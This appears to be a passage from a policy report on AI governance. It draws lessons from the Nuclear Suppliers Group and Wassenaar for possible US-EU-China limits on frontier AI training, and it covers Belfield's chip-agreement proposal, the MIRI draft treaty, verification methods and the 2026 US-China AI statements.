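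Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) describes how the European Commission added export controls without the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement as a whole. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted the additional controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as the kind of commitment it needed to list the items. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) then added them to the control list for all 27 countries from 15 November 2025.

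That was more than three and a half years after the invasion. Adding an item to Wassenaar's list can take up to three years even without a hostile member, so the workaround was no faster for the EU as a whole, though several national controls came much sooner. The workaround also leaves out Wassenaar members that have not adopted the extra controls. Companies must now compare several lists that differ in wording and coverage.

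Still, governments have not abandoned Wassenaar. Many national laws refer to its lists, and SIPRI observes that members used its meetings to discuss controls that they later adopted separately. Russia has weakened the regime, but so has the United States, whose Commerce Department reportedly restricted its officials' travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

When some members of a regime adopt a rule without waiting for consensus, they can lead the rest to follow. From 2008 to 2010, the Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to agree on stricter rules for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The objections came from countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Turkey, not from the great-power rivals. In July 2009, the G8 countries, which then included Russia, announced that they would apply the draft rules anyway, and the full group adopted a version in 2011.

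An AI agreement could not rely on this method if China refused. The other members can control exports of quantum computers and chipmaking machines without Russia's agreement because Russia supplies little of either. China trains some of the world's strongest models and makes its own chips. If China vetoed a stricter limit, the United States and the EU could still adopt it, but they would restrain only themselves.

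### Did economic systems matter?

In the 1970s, the communist members seemed to be the most reliable suppliers, suggesting that state ownership made restraint easier. The Soviet government could order its exporters not to sell, and it generally required foreign customers to return their used fuel, which contains plutonium. Meanwhile, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about the "crass business interests" that wanted to go on selling regardless.

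The Soviet Union exported few reactors, so it gave up few sales by being strict about nuclear exports. Russia appeared less strict once its nuclear industry badly needed foreign customers. By 1994, other NSG members were worried about its plans to supply India with enriched uranium and a power plant. A state that owns its exporters also collects their profits, which gives it a direct reason to approve a sale.

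State ownership does not guarantee obedience either. In 1995 a Chinese state-owned company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a centrifuge component, to a Pakistani weapons laboratory for roughly $70,000. Beijing said it had not known about the sale, and in 1996 it promised not to assist nuclear facilities that had no safeguards. Outsiders had no good way to find out whether the government had lost track of its own company or was not telling the truth.

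The nuclear trade is an imperfect way to compare private and state exporters because many Western suppliers were also state-owned, including Canada's reactor builder and much of the French industry. Still, the larger disputes show little sign that a country's type of economy determined whether it would resist or loosen a rule.

| Dispute | Government that resisted or loosened the rule | Its exporters | What it wanted |
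|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scope safeguards, 1975–77 | France, later joined by West Germany | Largely state-owned in France, private in West Germany | Sales, and for France independence from the NPT |
| Waiver for India, 2008 | United States | Private | A strategic partner |
| Reactors for Pakistan, from 2010 | China | State-owned | An ally on India's border |
| New Wassenaar controls, from 2022 | Russia | Largely state-owned | Fewer goods for others to withhold from it |

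Shared interest explains these cases better than bloc membership does. The Soviet Union and the United States could agree in 1975 because neither gained from another country having nuclear weapons, while two market democracies quarrelled over reactor orders. European governments did not act as a bloc either. Britain and France were on opposite sides in the 1970s, and in 2008 Ireland and Austria resisted a waiver that France supported.

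A member's economic system does affect what other governments can see. When a private company wants to sell a controlled machine, it applies for a licence, and its government reports any refusal to the other members. In a state-led economy, a ministry may stop or encourage the sale with a phone call, which leaves no refused licence to report.

Other suppliers face a related difficulty when they sell to a state-led economy. China received 25 percent of the EU's licensed dual-use exports by value in 2024, more than any other destination, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China's official policy encourages civilian buyers to share goods with the armed forces, and a licensing officer had to judge for each sale whether the buyer would do so.

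Nuclear suppliers have partly avoided having to judge whether a power company is truly civilian, because IAEA inspectors can check whether all of its uranium and plutonium is still there. Inspectors have no comparable way to account for AI. The same cluster of chips can train a shopping assistant and a targeting system on the same day, and American AI companies also work for their country's armed forces. An AI agreement that depended on separating civilian from military users would therefore be hard to check in the United States and harder in China, where outsiders can learn less from courts, journalists and company accounts.

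### When rivals cooperated

In 1974, Washington and Moscow both feared that any new nuclear-armed state could threaten them or draw them into a war. The nearest equivalent in AI is a criminal or terrorist who uses a capable model to attack a power grid or design a pathogen, in either China or the United States. American and Chinese interests may overlap enough here for common rules on which models companies can sell or publish. But each government most fears the other's own AI systems, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) never tried to limit its members' weapons.

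The nuclear powers took care that the Nuclear Suppliers Group would not constrain their own nuclear weapons. Stewart found that Britain's aims for the group's founding talks in 1975 included protecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state and sparing its industry unnecessary burdens. When the group drew up its dual-use list in the early 1990s, Britain's Ministry of Defence still worried that the controls might make it harder to buy equipment for British warheads.

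The group's history is therefore relevant to joint rules for exporting AI chips or models to third countries, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the United States and China would slow down their own laboratories.

AI suppliers could copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell to buyers that accept inspection. Nvidia and Huawei, for example, could sell chips only to data centres that accepted monitoring. But the group could leave inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957, and no such body exists for AI. AI inspectors would also find theft harder to detect, because copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, with no missing material to measure as there is when plutonium is stolen.

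The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could bring the few suppliers that mattered into one negotiation. Most steps in the AI supply chain also have few suppliers, but one of them is Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. Taiwan belongs to none of the export-control regimes today, though it applies similar controls under its own law. An AI group with China as a member would probably also have to leave Taiwan out and ask it to follow rules it had no vote on.

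Countries outside such a group would resent it, as France foresaw. China belongs to the NSG and emphasised its part in the group's work in a white paper published at the end of 2025. But at the United Nations it has criticised the regimes for restricting peaceful exports to developing countries, and SIPRI notes that in 2024 the General Assembly passed its third resolution reflecting such complaints. If Beijing joined Washington and Brussels in deciding who could have advanced AI, it would have to defend the kind of group it now criticises. It might still join if membership brought status or better access to chips, as India and Mexico joined regimes they had once distrusted.

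The nuclear suppliers also benefited from good timing. They first met during détente, when the superpowers were already negotiating limits on their missiles, and resumed meeting as the Cold War was ending. Wassenaar, too, began in the hopeful years after the Soviet collapse. The NSG's survival since 2022 suggests that a regime can continue at least its technical work after its members' initial goodwill has gone. But none of these groups began during a technological race between its main members.

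Both times, the nuclear suppliers came together only after a shock, and an AI disaster might bring Washington and Beijing together too. But India already had its bomb by the time the suppliers met, and Iraq had spent years buying equipment before they added that equipment to their control list. Similarly, if thousands of people have already downloaded a dangerous AI model, an export agreement will come too late for that model and can only cover later ones.

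## What a limit shared by the US, the EU and China would need

Plans to restrain frontier AI across the three blocs involve three different kinds of agreement. The United States and the EU could jointly deny China the means to build the strongest models. All three could agree not to supply dangerous models to anyone else. Or all three could cap their own laboratories' training.

### Three bargains

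| | Joint denial to China | Joint limits on supplying others | A cap on the blocs' own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Mainly the United States | All three, if they fear criminals and terrorists more than they value foreign users | All three, if they fear an uncontrollable system; otherwise mainly whoever is behind |
| Who can block it | The Dutch government, unless Washington overrides it | Any member, if the group works by consensus | The United States or China, by staying out |
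| Who can undercut it | Toolmakers, smugglers and cloud companies | Any developer that publishes its weights | Any of the three in secret, and later a fourth country |
| Closest precedent | CoCom | The Nuclear Suppliers Group | Arms-control treaties |

If the US and the EU jointly denied exports to China, Europe would bear much of the cost through ASML's lost sales, while American AI companies would keep their lead. China would have no vote on the controls, but it could retaliate by withholding minerals.

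China would give up the most under joint limits on supply, because its open-weight models win it foreign users. The US would mostly be promising that its companies will keep their best weights private, which they already do. China would probably want something in return, such as better access to chips. A single developer in a country outside the group could also undermine the agreement by publishing a comparable model.

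A training cap has no precedent among export-control regimes, but governments have limited their own weapons by treaty. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped their fleets of large warships, and some had to scrap existing ships. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They ratified the treaty only in 1990, after agreeing on better ways to measure the explosions. A training run is harder to observe than a large warship or an underground explosion.

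### Belfield's inspection agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes a two-part system modelled on the nuclear regime, in which the IAEA inspects countries and the NPT restricts sales to those that refuse inspection. An International AI Agency would write standards for testing and securing frontier models, monitor whether countries followed them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the chip-producing countries would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country that fell short could regain access by complying.

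Under the plan, a developer preparing a training run above about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would notify its government, submit a risk assessment, protect the weights from theft and let independent testers examine the model. The plan sets no ceiling on training, though regulators might eventually refuse permission for a run or a release. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it keeps covering only a few companies.

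The agency would grow out of the national AI safety institutes, which would share test results and turn their best methods into common standards. Monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and inspectors would visit data centres only later. Belfield allows years or decades for this. The IAEA existed for about thirteen years before it had a model agreement on inspections.

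The chip agreement would also develop in stages:

1. Chipmakers and large buyers record each advanced chip in a register. Reports from six companies would be enough to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. A chain of custody makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as location checks or limits on how many a user can connect.
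4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an American executive order required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Testing has gone better than reporting. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, although sharing results between two allies is much easier than agreeing on standards with China.

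Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons, and that inspectors cannot count software the way they count uranium. Belfield replies that testing will provide evidence of the danger, and that inspectors can monitor training, which needs huge amounts of equipment and electricity, even if they cannot count copies of the finished model.

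Another objection is that the agreement would divide the world into countries that may have advanced chips and countries that may not, as the NPT did with nuclear weapons. Belfield accepts that large importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent this. But the controls would cover only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips, and existing export controls already exclude some countries without offering them a way to regain access.

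China is the hardest case. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without it, because of hostility between China and the US, Chinese anger over the chip controls, and Western fears that Chinese inspectors would spy. At first, then, the plan would amount to a denial coalition with safety standards.

The offer of chips would also tempt Beijing less than it might have in 2024. In 2026 China held back H200s that Washington had already approved for sale. A government that turns away chips offered without inspection is unlikely to accept inspection in exchange for chips unless they are much better.

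### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. The halt might last decades, until researchers knew how to build such systems safely.

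The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty would sort training runs by the computation they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
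| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is a hundredth of Belfield's threshold and below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3, released in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

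To enforce these limits, governments would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own one. Each government would have to give the technical body a register of these chips, update it at least every 90 days, and report planned transfers 14 days in advance. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Clusters of 16 or fewer could stay where they were, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the ceiling even under favourable assumptions.

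The treaty also restricts research, since better methods would otherwise weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The restrictions would cover more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some companies. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so Scher and colleagues think officials could keep track of many of the key staff.

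An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a FLOP limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. This would allow a quicker response than CoCom's list reviews did, though either side could still keep an outdated limit in place.

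Countries that did not sign would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would watch how they used it. Members would pressure any country that pursued superintelligence, first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. Together the United States and China could withhold far more than either can alone, so most countries would have good reason to join. But the threat of disruption is much less believable against those two countries, which both have nuclear weapons.

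Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty with Beijing, so the draft borrows a solution from nuclear inspection. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### Objections to the treaty

The most obvious objection to a full treaty is that neither government wants one. Scher and colleagues agree, and propose starting with transparency measures that could prepare for it. They also admit that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI. A government would accept that only if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared its rival.

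Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until models become clearly dangerous, because by then inspectors would have to monitor what people do with them, which is more intrusive than monitoring training and perhaps impossible. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up progress towards superintelligence. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so a treaty signed today might already have to cover the use of finished models.

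Critics could also object that the research limits would censor useful science and be hard to check. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but see no other way to keep the cap effective. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without anyone noticing. A home government could also have an official sit in on interviews, which would discourage researchers from reporting a state project.

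The treaty would give governments new powers to track researchers and concentrate chips, and an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues answer that uncontrolled development is worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. This is a reason to accept the risk of abuse, but it does little to reduce that risk.

Finally, the chips would still exist, so a government that withdrew from the treaty could start a large run before others had time to react. Destroying the chips and the factories could delay such an attempt by a decade or more, but the world would also lose the safe uses of AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips under guard, with a possible limit on yearly production. Their approach relies heavily on inspectors noticing a violation before the run ends.

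### Why export licences cannot verify a training cap

An American laboratory can train a model in Texas on Nvidia chips without exporting anything. A Chinese developer using Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia needs no export licence either. In both cases, only the developer's own government can order it to stop, and the other side doubts that government's restraint.

A licence for a real export has a related weakness. It records who received the chips and what they promised to do with them, but a data centre can use the same chips to serve customers one month and train a new model the next.

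Export controls could still help enforce a cap after someone detected a violation. Members could refuse to supply the violator with new chips, spare parts or servicing. But its existing chips would keep working, probably for long enough to finish the training run.

### What inspectors could find

Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are and what they are running. The table lists the main ways to do this.

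| Check | What it could show | Readiness in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Companies could start one now | Smuggled chips, and chips that a government makes but does not declare |
| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared sites | Analysts already use both | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Inspection on site | Whether the declared chips are there and how the operator has connected them | Possible at large sites, but the US and China have agreed no procedure | Commercial and military secrets |
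| Repeating part of a declared job | Whether the operator described it truthfully | Needs more research and trials | Inspectors need the code and data |
| Checks built into chips | Where chips are, and eventually how people use them | Engineers have tested basic location checks; usage checks that can resist a state are years away | Tampering, and distrust of the manufacturer |

How well these checks need to work depends on where governments set the cap. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would easily find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and would probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The next table shows how long hidden clusters of those sizes would need, assuming the H100s ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

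| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Fairly high | 292 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | Low | 80 years | 292 days |

A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is much easier to verify than a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>. To exceed the higher cap, a cheater would need a site that intelligence agencies could probably find, or would have to wait years for a result. To exceed the lower one, a cheater could hide 1,000 chips and finish in a month, well before the next 90-day update of the register. The lower cap leaves a wider safety margin but requires much better detection. Even the higher cap would become harder to verify as chips improved.

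Smuggling has already made a complete register difficult. Nvidia knows where it shipped its chips, but not where smugglers took several hundred thousand of them. Beijing would have to find those chips, and Washington would have to believe that Beijing had declared them all. Outsiders would also need access to SMIC's factories to confirm how many chips SMIC had made for Huawei.

At a declared site, inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use. Chips that train a large model together exchange data much faster than chips that answer users' questions, so an operator could install connections too slow for training. But slow connections hamper reinforcement learning less, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, and much of the work is generating those attempts. Inspectors could instead ask for a record of each large job and rerun parts of the job to see whether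 the results match.

Companies and armies would resist such close inspection. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. He suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering. Scher and colleagues would allow military and intelligence sites to rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Governments would probably insist on this exception, but it would weaken inspection at the sites where a secret run would be easiest to hide.

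### Could the chips report on themselves?

Chips that reported their own use would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends puzzles to randomly selected chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. In another, a chip needs regular electronic permission from another party and slows down or stops without it.

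None of this is ready to police a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to build features that could withstand secret tampering by a state. Weaker versions might take only months. Having seen little progress by late 2025, they kept the same estimate, which implies that the features would be ready in 2027 to 2030 at the earliest. Adding them to existing chips could take another year or two. Until then, the treaty they propose would require constant on-site monitoring, and operators would have to turn off any chips that inspectors could not check.

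Rivals would also have to trust the design. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained tracking or remote-shutdown features. American officials would be just as wary of a security module from Huawei. The two countries might have to design the module together, or at least let each other's engineers take it apart.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

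The US and Chinese governments have published much less about AI than their officials have described in speeches and interviews. Their main written commitments date from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announces an AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same text, but used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

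These are matching public statements, not a signed treaty, and their AI provisions don't limit training, chips or model releases. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Under a future cap, a government that detected a suspicious training run could also use the incident channel to ask about it before responding with a run of its own.

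| Date in 2026 | Claim or commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September | Hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel | Matching statements from both governments |
| September | Jointly prevent the misuse of AI | Remarks by China's foreign minister |
| November | Adopt some "joint guardrails" | Remarks by Trump |
| November | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Television interview with the US treasury secretary |

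The promise to prevent misuse comes closest to a joint limit on supplying others. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the visit that the presidents had agreed on it. But his ministry's list of eight outcomes does not include the promise.

In October Wang called on China and the US to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not specify a cap or a method of inspection. China has also been building support elsewhere. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, as Asia Times reported. Those partners want access to AI, so Beijing would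 find it easier to persuade them to accept rules on safe use than limits on supply.

Trump has shown less interest than Xi in common rules. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. They took much the same positions in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump did say the two had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

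China's calls for safety also suit its interests. A cap would stop American companies from using their larger supply of chips to pull further ahead, and Beijing gives up nothing by endorsing general language about human control. Its willingness to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be a better test of its position.

The claim about military AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who made it on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded in writing that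 Xi and President Biden wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrower, but each government could cite its text to the other.

Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen talks did not settle the disputes over AI chips and export controls. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the presidents met. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for the overall relationship. Washington is therefore discussing common risks with Beijing while tightening its restrictions on China's access to chips. It can do both in a dialogue, but the two policies would conflict under a treaty that required China to declare all its chips, because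 American officials could use the declarations to find gaps in their own controls.

### Europe's interest and its leverage

The EU would give up less than the United States or China under a training cap, because it has few companies that train frontier models. Its AI Act already imposes extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of Belfield's figure. The Act does not prohibit larger runs, but it gives European officials experience with defining and reporting training compute.

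Europe's main leverage is ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. This leverage is better suited to limiting future chip production than to stopping a training run on existing chips. The Dutch government also controls it more than the EU does, and using it against the US would be risky because ASML relies on American components.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would weaken Europe's position further. The Executive Council would have to unanimously approve sales of chipmaking equipment, even sales between treaty members. The United States or China could therefore veto an ASML sale to a factory in Germany, while the EU would initially have no seat on the council. The draft leaves room on the council for other powers with special leverage over AI, and European governments would have good reason to demand a seat before agreeing to let it control ASML's exports.

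For now, European governments are more concerned with access to American models. The G7's "trusted partners" idea is meant to make that access more secure. It would not limit anyone's training, and China is not in the G7. If members made access conditional on common testing and security standards, the scheme could become the kind of first stage among allies that Belfield expects.

France has also sought a broader agreement. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing done "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI,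 Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the promise of outside testing covers some of the largest American developers.
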